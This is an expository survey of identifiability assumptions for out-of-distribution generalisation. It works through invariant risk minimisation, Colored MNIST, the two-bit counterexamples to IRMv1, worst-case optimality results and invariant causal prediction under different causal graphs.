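# When a classifier can be guaranteed to use only causal features: identifiability assumptions for generalising to unseen environments

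## The learning problem: several training environments and an unseen one

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. A computer fits the classifier to labelled examples, and the standard guarantees cover only new inputs from the same source as those examples. Out-of-distribution generalisation is the problem of predicting well on inputs from a different source. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, illustrates the difference with translation software fitted to United Nations documents. New UN documents test the software in-distribution, while requests from ordinary users test it out-of-distribution because they use different words and longer or shorter sentences.

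In domain generalisation, the training examples come from several environments, such as different hospitals, countries or cameras. Researchers hope that comparing these environments will show which regularities persist and which are specific to one environment. Whether the comparison can show this depends on assumptions that the data do not supply.

### Cows, camels and coloured digits

The usual illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it had reached a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

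Later papers sometimes retell this as an experiment. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) attributes a trained cow-and-camel network to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). Beery, Van Horn and Perona did not train one. They showed a few pictures of cows to a commercial tagging service, which returned "cow" with confidence 0.99 for a cow on an alpine pasture but did not include "cow" in its top five labels for either of two seaside pictures. Their error rates come from photographs of wild animals taken by fixed, automatically triggered cameras. A classifier mislabelled 19% of the pictures from camera locations in its training data and 41% of those from new locations in the same region.

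Current vision models still rely on an object's surroundings. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested five families of models on objects in usual and unusual contexts and found performance gaps of 5.4 to 11 percentage points. The gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not reduce it. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto less and less related backgrounds, and the accuracy of 35 models fell by roughly 9 to 19 points. When the object was removed entirely, six representative models still picked its label from about a thousand classes 13.3% of the time. The background therefore carries information about the label, and a procedure that minimises training error will use it.

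Arjovsky and colleagues built a cleaner example for theory, Colored MNIST, from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Each image first gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. A random flip then changes that label with probability 0.25 to give the final label. The image is coloured red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but the colour is then swapped with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

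| Environment | Shape agrees with the label | Colour agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

A network trained in the ordinary way had 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation, the method Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, gave 70.8% on the training environments and 66.9% on the test environment. A network given only grey images, and so unable to use colour, reached 73.0% on the test environment.

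The 66.9% needs a caveat, because the accuracy of such methods depends on how their settings are chosen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reran the comparison under fixed rules. With settings chosen on data from the training environments, invariant risk minimisation scored about 10% on the reversed colours, no better than ordinary training. With settings chosen on the test environment, it scored about 65%. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) reached 76.0% without tuning on the test environment, which is about the highest accuracy possible from shape alone, using a new method that relies on different assumptions about how the data arise.

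The classifiers in the two examples fail for different reasons. A cow's shape fits the label "cow" perfectly, while the green background fits it only 80% or 90% of the time. Arjovsky points out that minimising the training error would therefore select shape, given unlimited and sufficiently varied data from even one environment. The failure on the beach thus comes from limited data. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, so more data would not stop the classifier from relying on colour.

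### Environments, latent features and causes

An environment is a source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. In the cow example, one environment might be Britain, where 90% of cows stand on grass, and another might be Goa in India, where 80% do and more stand on beaches. This small difference is the only sign that grass is not part of being a cow, and pooling and shuffling the pictures removes it. Shuffling is common practice. The compilers of MNIST mixed the digits of different writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other, and so lost the record of what stays the same from writer to writer.

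Pixels do not cause labels in any useful sense, so the theory places the causes among unobserved quantities called latent features, such as the animal's shape and the background. A mixing function turns these features into the observed input. Ahuja and colleagues write this as X = S(Z₁, Z₂), where Z₁ are the invariant features, Z₂ are the spurious ones and S is the mixing function. The learner sees only the input X and the label Y.

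A structural causal model states how the variables arise. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, that gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and of independent noise. Arjovsky and colleagues use a small one with three variables, in which the arrow means "takes its value from":

X₁ ← noise with variance σ²

Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

Here X₁ causes Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. Each intervention replaces one or more of the equations and creates a new environment. Suppose the two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A least-squares regression of Y on X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and gives X₁ a weight near zero. X₂ is the better predictor in training because it equals Y plus a little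 noise. If an intervention then sets X₂ to one million, the joint regression's predictions are off by about 900,000, while the regression on X₁ works as before.

If an intervention rewrites the equation for Y, what was learnt in earlier environments may no longer apply. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore allow only interventions that create no causal loops, leave the average of Y given its direct causes unchanged, and keep the variance of Y around that average within a finite range.

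An invariant feature is a latent feature whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. A spurious feature predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. A causal feature is a direct cause of the label. Under the interventions just described, the direct causes of Y, taken together, are invariant, but invariant features are not always causal, as Ahuja and colleagues note of those in the literature. Invariance alone also doesn't make a feature useful. For example, a predictor that ignores the input and always returns the same value uses nothing that varies, but it predicts badly.

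The support of a variable is the set of values that it takes with positive probability or density. In Colored MNIST, both colours and all the digits occur in training, so the test environment changes only how often each colour appears with each digit. If no training photograph shows a beach, a beach lies outside the training support of the background feature, and this kind of change is harder to generalise to.

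### The worst case, and why it needs a limit

A loss function ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the true label. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there, Rᵉ(f) = E[ℓ(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)]. Let E_train be the set of training environments and E_all the larger set of environments in which the predictor may have to work. The worst-case risk of f is the largest of its risks over E_all, and the aim is to find the predictor that makes it smallest:

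min over f of ( max over e in E_all of Rᵉ(f) )

One could instead average over environments. Arjovsky grants that this would make sense if we knew how likely each environment was, but such knowledge seldom comes as a probability distribution, and the resulting integrals are often intractable. The maximum also has a defect, because one very noisy environment can dominate it. Two predictors that do equally badly there then count as equal, even if one is far better everywhere else.

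Any guarantee depends on which environments E_all contains. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and a method, no matter which, returns the classifier f. If E_all includes an environment whose labels follow 1 − f, then f is wrong on every input there, and its worst-case error is one.

That argument, from Ahuja and colleagues, applies to every algorithm and any amount of training data, so some restriction on the unseen environments is unavoidable. Arjovsky observes that a useful restriction must hold at least approximately in real problems and be strong enough for some algorithm to exploit, and that these two requirements are in tension.

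### From pooled training to invariant risk minimisation

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training method, chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled examples. When the environments are of equal size, this is equivalent to minimising the sum of Rᵉ(f) over E_train. Arjovsky considers ERM essentially the best choice if the test environments come from the same population of environments as the training ones, the goal is good average performance, and nothing else is known. In the three-variable example, ERM puts nearly all the weight on X₂, and its worst-case risk has no upper limit.

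Minimising the largest training risk instead of the average does not help. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, and in the example minimising any such average again gives X₂ a large weight. The method interpolates between the training environments. The problem requires a method that uses the change in the weight on X₂ from 0.91 to 0.95.

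Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does so by splitting the predictor in two. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction, so that the whole predictor is w∘Φ. The objective is:

minimise over Φ and w: the sum over e in E_train of Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: for every e in E_train, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w in environment e

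The second line adds a constraint to ERM, requiring the same classifier to be the best possible in each training environment. For squared error and logarithmic loss (the usual loss for predicted probabilities), the best classifier is the conditional expectation of Y given the features. The constraint therefore requires that expectation to agree across the training environments wherever their feature values overlap.

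In the coloured digits example, the probability of label 1 given a red image is about 0.8 in the first training environment and 0.9 in the second, so no single classifier on top of colour is optimal in both. Shape matches the label with probability 0.75 in both environments, so it satisfies the constraint. If the loss only counts errors, however, "red means 1" is the best rule on colour in both environments, and colour satisfies the constraint too.

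The objective is bilevel: to check the constraint for one candidate Φ, the computer must solve a separate minimisation in every environment, and it must repeat this for each new candidate. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a practical version, IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: the sum over e in E_train of [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

In this formula, Φ is the entire predictor and outputs the prediction itself, while w is now a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the prediction. The gradient ∇w measures how the risk in environment e would change if w moved slightly away from 1. If rescaling the predictions would lower the risk there, 1 is not the optimal classifier for that environment, so the gradient is not zero and its square adds a penalty. The number λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the penalty against the ordinary risk. The value of w is fixed because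 otherwise one could shrink Φ and enlarge w to compensate, driving the penalty towards zero without changing any prediction.

For the coloured digits, suppose the loss is logarithmic and the two labels are equally common. The best predictor from colour alone, fitted to the pooled data, gives the label indicated by the colour a probability of 85%. That is too confident for the first environment and not confident enough for the second, and the two squared gradients add up to about 0.015. The best predictor from shape alone has no penalty, but its loss, summed over the two environments, is 1.125, against 0.845 for colour. Between these two predictors, shape therefore has the lower penalised loss only when λ exceeds about 19. With a weaker penalty, the procedure selects the colour predictor, which is one reason the experimental results depend so heavily on the choice of settings.

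IRMv1 is also a looser condition than IRM. A representation that returns zero for every input has a zero gradient in every environment, even when zero is a poor prediction, so only the ordinary risk term penalises it. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. They were unable to prove a similar result for nonlinear models.

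### What an identifiability assumption is

If the colour flip in Colored MNIST had probability 0.15 in both training environments, colour would agree with the label 85% of the time in each, and shape 75% of the time. In the unseen environment, shape might keep the same relation to the label while colour's relation reverses, or the opposite might happen. Both cases produce identical training distributions, so no algorithm could tell them apart with any amount of training data, and each calls for a different classifier.

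An identifiability assumption is a statement about how the data arise that rules out such rival worlds. The causal feature is identifiable if the assumptions and the distributions of the training environments leave only one candidate for it, up to some stated ambiguity such as a change of scale. If more than one candidate remains, more samples from the same environments cannot settle which is causal. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that, in a linear model, the invariant part can remain undetermined even with unlimited data when the spurious features do not shift between environments.

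Several environments that differ are not sufficient either. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, note that determining how sensitive each feature is to a change of environment takes structural assumptions or causal knowledge beyond the observations from finitely many environments. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim likewise hold that the source data alone cannot reveal which mechanisms are invariant. They settle for partial identification, in which the data and the assumptions narrow the best prediction for the new environment to a set of possibilities, and the learner guards against the worst of them.

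The assumptions that can close the gap are of four kinds:

- Causal graph: which latent features cause the label, which are effects of it, whether a hidden common cause connects them, and which of the equations an unseen environment may change.
- Label noise: whether the invariant features settle the label completely, as an animal's shape does, or leave a remainder about which the spurious features carry information, as the 25% flips do in Colored MNIST.
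- Training environments: how many there are, and in how many directions the relation between spurious features and label varies among them.
- Support: whether the feature values in an unseen environment have already occurred in training.

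## What it means for an invariant feature to be identified

Researchers use "identifying the invariant feature" to mean several different things. Arjovsky and colleagues state that if E_all contains every environment that valid interventions can produce, a predictor is invariant across E_all exactly when it has the lowest possible worst-case risk, and exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the label. A predictor can have some of these properties without the others when E_all is smaller, or when researchers have checked invariance only in the training environments.

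### Four targets

- Transfer of invariance: every representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across E_all.
- Recovery of the features: the learned representation equals the true invariant features up to an invertible transformation.
- An invariant decision boundary: the label that the classifier assigns depends only on the invariant features.
- Minimal worst-case risk: no other predictor has a lower maximum risk over E_all.

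Transfer means that invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all environments, E_all. Whether it holds depends on the environments and the chosen notion of invariance, not on which predictor the learner picks. Arjovsky and colleagues treat proving it as the harder half of their argument. For the other half, they use standard error bounds to show that if a predictor is invariant across E_all and has low training error, it also has low error in the other environments.

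*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) formally defines recovery as block-identifiability. Let c be the true invariant features and ĉ the learned ones. The learner has block-identified c if ĉ = h(c) for some invertible function h, so that ĉ contains all the information in c and nothing else. Individual features may stay mixed. For example, if c consists of an animal's leg length and neck length, ĉ could consist of their sum and difference.

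Transfer does not guarantee an invariant decision boundary. In the coloured-digit example, two training environments are enough to determine which representations are invariant, yet ordinary training on the same data produces a classifier that relies on colour.

*Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) gives conditions under which a learner recovers both the invariant features and the environment-dependent ones, each up to an invertible function. A classifier can then be trained on the invariant features alone, but one trained on both sets can still rely on the environment-dependent features. In the more general framework of *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024), the invariant features are identifiable, but the varying ones are not without further assumptions, such as independence.

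A classifier that answers "camel" whenever the legs exceed a certain length uses only shape. Its decision boundary is invariant, but nobody could reconstruct the leg length from its answers.

A classifier can reach the minimal worst-case risk even when transfer fails. Transfer fails with a single training environment because every representation is trivially invariant in training, including one that keeps only the background. In the cow example, ordinary training on unlimited and varied data would still select shape and make no errors on the beach. In some classification problems, a classifier can reach the minimal worst-case risk while using spurious features.

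A good result in one test environment is weak evidence of a low worst-case risk. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) searched the causal models consistent with the assumed graph and the training data for the one on which IRM performs worst. IRM's risk under that model was much higher than earlier reports based on one held-out environment had suggested.

### Three notions of invariance

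The weakest common notion of invariance, the one behind IRM, requires only that the average label given Φ(X) be the same in every environment. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) connects this notion to calibration, the property that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Suppose a classifier gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of being ill, and 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. This difference suggests that the classifier relies on something unstable. The paper proves that a classifier calibrated in every training environment is invariant across them. Conversely, any invariant classifier can be calibrated in all of them by transforming its output, without raising its squared error in any environment.

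A stronger notion requires the whole distribution of the label given Φ(X) to stay the same. This adds nothing when the label has only two values, because its mean then fixes its distribution, but it can add a lot for numerical labels. In the three-variable model of the previous section, the average of Y given X₁ is X₁ in both training environments, but the variance around that average is 10 in one and 20 in the other. So X₁ satisfies the condition on the mean but violates the condition on the distribution, even though it is the cause of Y. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, choose the condition on the mean because it allows the amount of noise to differ between environments.

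The strongest of the three requires the joint distribution of Φ(X) and Y to stay the same across environments. Any predictor built on Φ then has the same risk in every environment, so its training risk is also its worst-case risk. But no representation satisfies this condition if the distribution of the label changes between environments, as it does when one country's photographs contain more cows than another's. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) nevertheless works with sets of environments that share such a joint distribution.

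How much the choice of invariance condition matters depends on the model. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) analyses a simple linear model with two training environments, where calibration and several other invariance conditions from the literature each force the classifier to ignore the spurious features.

If both labels are equally common in every environment, even a representation that maps every input to the same value meets all three conditions. An invariance condition therefore needs a partner that rewards information, and researchers have supplied one in different ways:

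- *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* adds a sufficiency condition, which requires the representation to retain the information in the invariant features.
- *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) selects the invariant representation that carries the most information about the label. The accompanying theorem says that this solves the worst-case problem if, besides a technical condition, every other invariant representation is a function of that one.
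- *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) makes assumptions about the data instead. Omitting a truly invariant variable must break invariance, adding a spurious one must make the association differ between environments, and spurious variables must not exactly compensate for omitted ones.

The last two require a single best invariant candidate. IRM picks the one with the lowest training risk, which can go wrong in two ways.

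### The two-bit model

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the coloured digits to two bits. X₁ stands for shape and X₂ for colour:

Y = 1 or −1, with equal probability

X₁ = Y, with the sign flipped with probability α

X₂ = Y, with the sign flipped with probability βₑ

The noise α is the same in every environment, while βₑ varies. The loss is half the squared error, so always predicting 0 gives a loss of 0.5.

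Because there are only four possible inputs, Kamath and colleagues can list every group of inputs that a representation might merge and check whether the group's average label depends on βₑ. They find that only two predictors are invariant in the sense of IRM, one that always returns 0 and one that returns (1 − 2α)X₁. Any two different training environments are enough to establish this, so transfer holds.

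The original coloured digits correspond to α = 0.25, with βₑ = 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 at test. Ordinary training again produces a predictor that relies on colour, and its loss at test is 0.985. The IRM predictor uses only the first bit, predicts 0.5 or −0.5, and has a loss of 0.375 both in training and at test.

IRMv1, however, approximates a linear form of IRM, in which the classifier w on top of the representation must be linear. The linear form requires the gradient from the previous section to be exactly zero in every training environment, and IRMv1 approaches this condition as the penalty weight λ grows. At 25% noise, the linear form gives the same predictor as exact IRM.

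It does not at 10% noise, where the training environments have βₑ = 0.2 and 0.25 and the test environment again has 0.9.

| | Ordinary training | Exact IRM | Linear form of IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Prediction for X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss in training, βₑ = 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss in training, βₑ = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
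| Loss at test, βₑ = 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The linear form depends on colour even more than ordinary training does. All three predictors still assign the same labels, because the sign of each prediction follows X₁. The linear form succeeds if judged by its decision boundary, but the confidence of its predictions is wrong, and its worst-case squared loss is far from minimal.

A short calculation, which Kamath and colleagues credit to Léon Bottou, shows where the extra solution comes from. Write the predictor as φ = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, and let a = 1 − 2α and bₑ = 1 − 2βₑ. For squared loss, a zero gradient means that E[φ²] = E[φY], which works out as:

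w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂abₑ = w₁a + w₂bₑ

Both sides are linear in bₑ. If the equation holds for two different values of bₑ, the terms with bₑ must balance separately from the terms without it:

w₂(2aw₁ − 1) = 0 and w₁² + w₂² = aw₁

If w₂ = 0, then w₁ is either 0 or a, and these are the two truly invariant predictors. If w₂ is not zero, then w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²), which gives two more solutions, one with a positive weight on colour and one with a negative weight. These two exist only when a² is greater than 1/2, which means α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854, so they do not exist in the original problem, where α = 0.25. At α = 0.1, their weights are 0.625 on shape and ±0.331 on colour.

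The last two equations do not depend on the environment. A predictor that satisfies them has a zero gradient for every value of βₑ, so adding more environments does not rule it out. Transfer therefore holds for the linear notion of invariance too. A predictor that meets this notion in the training environments meets it in every environment, but the notion admits too many predictors.

The gradient condition only means that multiplying all the predictions by one number would not help. In the training environment with βₑ = 0.2, the extra solution predicts 0.96 when both bits are 1 and 0.29 when they disagree, while the true averages are 0.95 and 0.38. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, and the errors cancel in the gradient. A classifier w that could change each prediction separately would correct both, and the corrections would differ between environments.

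More environments could still help if they changed which solution has the lowest training loss. At 10% noise, the solution with the positive colour weight has a lower loss than the truly invariant predictor as long as βₑ is below about 0.28. The linear form therefore selects the right predictor only if the average βₑ over the training environments lies between 0.29 and 0.71. Above that range, it selects the solution with the negative colour weight. A larger λ worsens the problem by moving IRMv1 from the solution of ordinary training towards that of the linear form, which raises the weight on colour from 0.25 to 0.33. The same failure occurs with logarithmic loss when α is below about 0.077.

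The failure also occurs in neural networks, but it is milder. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on actual coloured digits with 100 randomly chosen settings. In the original problem, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. In the 10% version, the two were about equal, although the exact solutions suggest that IRMv1 should do worse. Its disadvantage was more visible in networks that processed the digit and the colour separately.

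Calibration avoids the cancellation because it requires every predicted value to be right on its own. Wald and colleagues show that, in the two-bit model, requiring calibration in both training environments leaves only the truly invariant predictor and the constant one. They also trained many models on the coloured digits and found that test accuracy had a correlation of −0.92 with average calibration error and −0.59 with the IRMv1 penalty, both of which can be measured on the training environments. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also concluded that IRMv1 does not reliably produce the invariance it is meant to.

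### Two invariant predictors

Replacing the linear form with exact IRM would not remove every failure. Kamath and colleagues construct a second family of environments, in which two features each have a stable relation to the label. Each feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and a number θ between −1/6 and 1/3 specifies the environment. In every environment, X₁ is equally likely to take each value. X₂ is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ and is otherwise equally likely to be −1 or 1. The label is again 1 or −1, and its average is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone, whatever θ is. Given both features, the average depends on θ, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them.

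| Predictor | Loss in environment θ | Highest loss over all environments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3X₁ | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.3X₂ | 0.47 + 0.09θ | approaches 0.50 |

If θ is negative in all the training environments, 0.3X₂ has the lower training loss, and IRM selects it. As θ approaches 1/3, the relation between X₂ and the label stays the same, but X₂ is almost always 0 and is rarely informative about the label, so the predictor does no better than a constant.

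Transfer holds in this example for almost every choice of two or more training environments, and the selected predictor uses only an invariant feature. IRM fails only on worst-case risk. Requiring the full conditional distribution to be invariant would not help, because the label is binary. Joint invariance would exclude X₂, whose own distribution changes with θ, but it would also exclude sensible predictors in other problems. The condition in *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* also fails here, because neither X₁ nor X₂ is a function of the other.

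Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) show in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* that using all the stable information does not always give the lowest worst-case error. They divide the input variables into those whose causal mechanisms change between environments and those whose mechanisms do not. They then build predictors from the stable variables, using the causal graph to remove the influence of the changing mechanisms. In a small example with binary variables, a predictor that uses the one stable variable has a higher worst-case squared error than one that leaves it out. They also prove that using the whole stable set is optimal if, among the variables the label directly causes, none is downstream of one whose mechanism changes.

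### When IRM minimises worst-case risk

Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give conditions under which none of this can happen to exact IRM. They split the observed input into two parts, X₁ and X₂. E_all contains every distribution in which the label has one fixed conditional distribution given X₁. The distribution of X₁ may change, and X₂ may be related to X₁ and the label in any way. This set of environments comes from *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015).

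For squared loss, and with IRM searching over continuous functions, they prove that every solution of IRM minimises the worst-case risk if four conditions hold:

1. Invariance transfers: the continuous representations that are invariant in training are exactly those that are invariant across E_all.
2. The training environments, taken together, cover the whole range of X₁.
3. The representation has at least as many dimensions as X₁.
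4. The label has a continuous probability density given X₁.

Invariance here means that the full conditional distribution stays the same. For classification with logarithmic loss, the fourth condition is instead that at least two labels must be possible for every value of X₁. The cow example in the previous section violates this condition because the cow's shape determines the label.

One of the proof's two main parts shows that the conditional mean E[Y | X₁] has the lowest worst-case squared error, which *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* had already established. For any other predictor and any environment, one can construct a second environment with the same X₁ and Y but with X₂ drawn independently of both. X₂ doesn't help predict Y there, so the other predictor's risk is no lower than that of the conditional mean, whose risk is the same in both environments. The other predictor's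 worst-case risk is therefore at least as high as the conditional mean's.

The other part shows that an invariant representation can depend only on X₁. Suppose Φ changes when X₂ moves from u to v while X₁ stays fixed. We can then construct one environment where u occurs with label 1 and v with label 0, and another where the pairing is reversed. Φ's value at u indicates label 1 in the first environment and label 0 in the second, so Φ is not invariant. This construction works only if both labels are possible at that value of X₁, which is why the classification theorem needs its extra condition.

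When both parts hold, IRM amounts to ordinary training on X₁ alone. Its solution equals the conditional mean wherever there are training data, and coverage and continuity extend this equality to the whole range of X₁.

The example with two invariant predictors doesn't contradict the theorem. In an E_all as large as this one, the relation between X₂ and the label would change in some environments. X₂ would then be invariant in training but not across E_all, which violates the first condition.

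Toyota and Fukumizu show that solving IRM's minimisation problem exactly gives the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk, without assuming a linear or Gaussian model. Earlier results had not established this. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* shows which predictor has the lowest worst-case risk, but not that IRM finds it. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed that, in a linear Gaussian model, IRM relies only on invariant features, but they did not relate its solution to the worst case. Arjovsky and colleagues proved transfer for linear models.

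They assume transfer rather than prove it, and note that no sufficient conditions for it are known in their setting. They also assume an exact solution to IRM, so the theorem does not cover IRMv1. Finally, X₁ is a block of the observed input in their setting, whereas the shape of an animal in a photograph is not, because the mixing function has combined it with the background.

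## Assumptions about the causal graph

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from every direct cause to its effect. Toyota and Fukumizu assume that the label has one fixed conditional distribution given part of the input. The graph and a list of the equations that environments may change together show when this assumption is reasonable and what stays fixed when it is not.

### Invariant causal prediction

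Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a simple fact. If no environment intervenes on the label's own equation, the label depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, so its distribution given those causes is the same in every environment. In a linear model this reads

Yᵉ = Xᵉγ + εᵉ

where the coefficients γ are non-zero only for the direct causes, and the noise εᵉ is independent of those causes and has the same distribution in every environment. The distribution of the inputs may change in any way. The statement holds for the complete set of direct causes. If one is missing, or an indirect cause stands in for it, the relation can change between environments.

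Invariant causal prediction uses this fact in reverse, to search for the causes:

1. For each subset of the input variables, test whether the regression of the label on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in every environment.
2. Keep every subset that passes.
3. Return only the variables that belong to all the subsets kept.

If the test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, the true set of direct causes passes at least 95% of the time. Whenever it passes, the intersection of the accepted subsets contains only direct causes. The procedure therefore selects a false cause at most 5% of the time, however few or similar the environments are. In simulations of 100 kinds of linear model, its error rate stayed within this limit, while those of the rival methods reached 40% and more.

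In exchange for this guarantee, the procedure may return only some of the causes, or none. With a single environment there are no differences between environments to detect, so even the empty subset passes and the intersection is empty. Each additional environment can only eliminate subsets, so with unlimited data the set of identified causes either grows or stays the same.

Peters and colleagues applied the method to records of 4,739 American pupils to find what causes someone to obtain a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into two environments by whether they lived more than 10 miles from a four-year college. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of attributes, 1,565 passed. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree had an effect clearly different from zero across all of these subsets. Other attributes may also be causes, but these two environments were not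 enough to establish this.

A poorly chosen intervention can also make the method miss a direct cause. Suppose Y = A + B + noise and B = −A + noise, so that A's two influences on Y cancel. One new environment sets A to 0 and another sets B to 0. If the noise terms of A and B have the same distribution, Y has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty subset passes and the method returns nothing. Setting each variable to a value other than its average would avoid this. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear Gaussian models, intervening in this way on every input variable, one at a time, is enough to recover all the direct causes.

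The method has done fairly well in cases where its results can be tested experimentally. On yeast gene data, it predicted eight cause-and-effect pairs that could be tested with gene deletions, and six were correct. Random guessing would have been correct about 9% of the time.

### Valid interventions

Invariant causal prediction requires the label's noise to have the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues relax this requirement. Their valid interventions, introduced in the first section, cannot change the label's average given its direct causes, but they can change the variance around that average within a finite range.

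In the three-variable model, the noise variance differs between the two training environments, so invariant causal prediction rejects the cause X₁. It also rejects every other subset and returns nothing. IRM accepts X₁ because it compares only averages.

A valid intervention may also add arrows among the other variables, as long as it creates no loops. In Arjovsky's example, rerouting a fluid from one city to another makes a quantity in the second city depend on one in the first. Neither approach lets an environment change how the label responds on average to its causes. A later section covers that case.

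### Four graphs compared

The graphs below differ in why a useful feature F is related to the label Y. In the numerical examples, F and Y are each either 0 or 1, and they agree 75% of the time when the two values are equally common.

| Graph | What stays fixed | Is a predictor built on it best in the worst case? |
|---|---|---|
| F → Y | The label given the feature | Yes, if spurious features can become useless in any environment |
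| Y → F | The feature given the label | Only if label frequencies are fixed, or the predictor allows for their changing |
| F ← H → Y, with F → Y as well | The distribution of the error left by the causal effect | Only if environments can disturb F without limit |
| F → Y, with sampling that depends on Y | The feature given the label | As for Y → F |

**The feature causes the label.** An environment may change how common each value of F is, but F = 1 still gives label 1 with probability 0.75. By the argument from the previous section, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than one based on this probability, as long as E_all includes, for each environment, another in which the spurious features carry no information. However, the share of label-1 examples that have F = 1 does change, rising from 75% to 96% if F = 1 in 90% of all examples.

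**The label causes the feature** when, for example, a disease damages blood vessels. In this case, the share of label-1 examples with F = 1 stays at 75% across environments, but the probability of the label given the feature depends on how common the label is. If 90% of training examples have label 1, label 1 has probability 0.96 when F = 1 and 0.75 when F = 0, so the most accurate classifier always predicts 1. It is right only 10% of the time in an environment where 10% of examples have label 1. A classifier fitted to equally common labels predicts the value of F and is right 75% of the time at any label frequency. No other classifier has a lower worst-case error rate if the possible environments include one where the labels are equally common and the spurious features are useless.

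It can be hard to decide which of these two graphs applies. The intention to write a 7 causes the strokes on the page, so digit recognition is a case of Y → F. But if the label is what an annotator wrote after looking at the image, the image causes the label. Arjovsky and colleagues take the second view of most image classification. They contrast it with predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray, where the label does not come from the image.

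**A hidden common cause affects both F and Y.** Let H and N be independent with variances 1 and v, and let F = H + N and Y = F + H, where only v changes between environments. The causal effect of F on Y is 1, but regressing Y on F gives a slope of 1 + 1/(1 + v), because F is correlated with H. The slope therefore varies with the environment, while the distribution of Y − F stays fixed because Y − F = H.

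Peters and colleagues extend their method to such cases by searching for coefficients whose errors have the same distribution in every environment. Ordinary regression cannot find these coefficients, so the search takes a lot of computation. They prove that two environments can be enough if the second adds independent noise to the features in every direction.

In this example, the causal predictor has a squared error of 1 in every environment. A predictor with slope 1.5 has an error of 0.25 + 0.25v, which is at most 0.5 when v is at most 1. The causal predictor's worst-case error is therefore twice as large when disturbances are this small, but at v = 100 the other predictor's error is 25.25.

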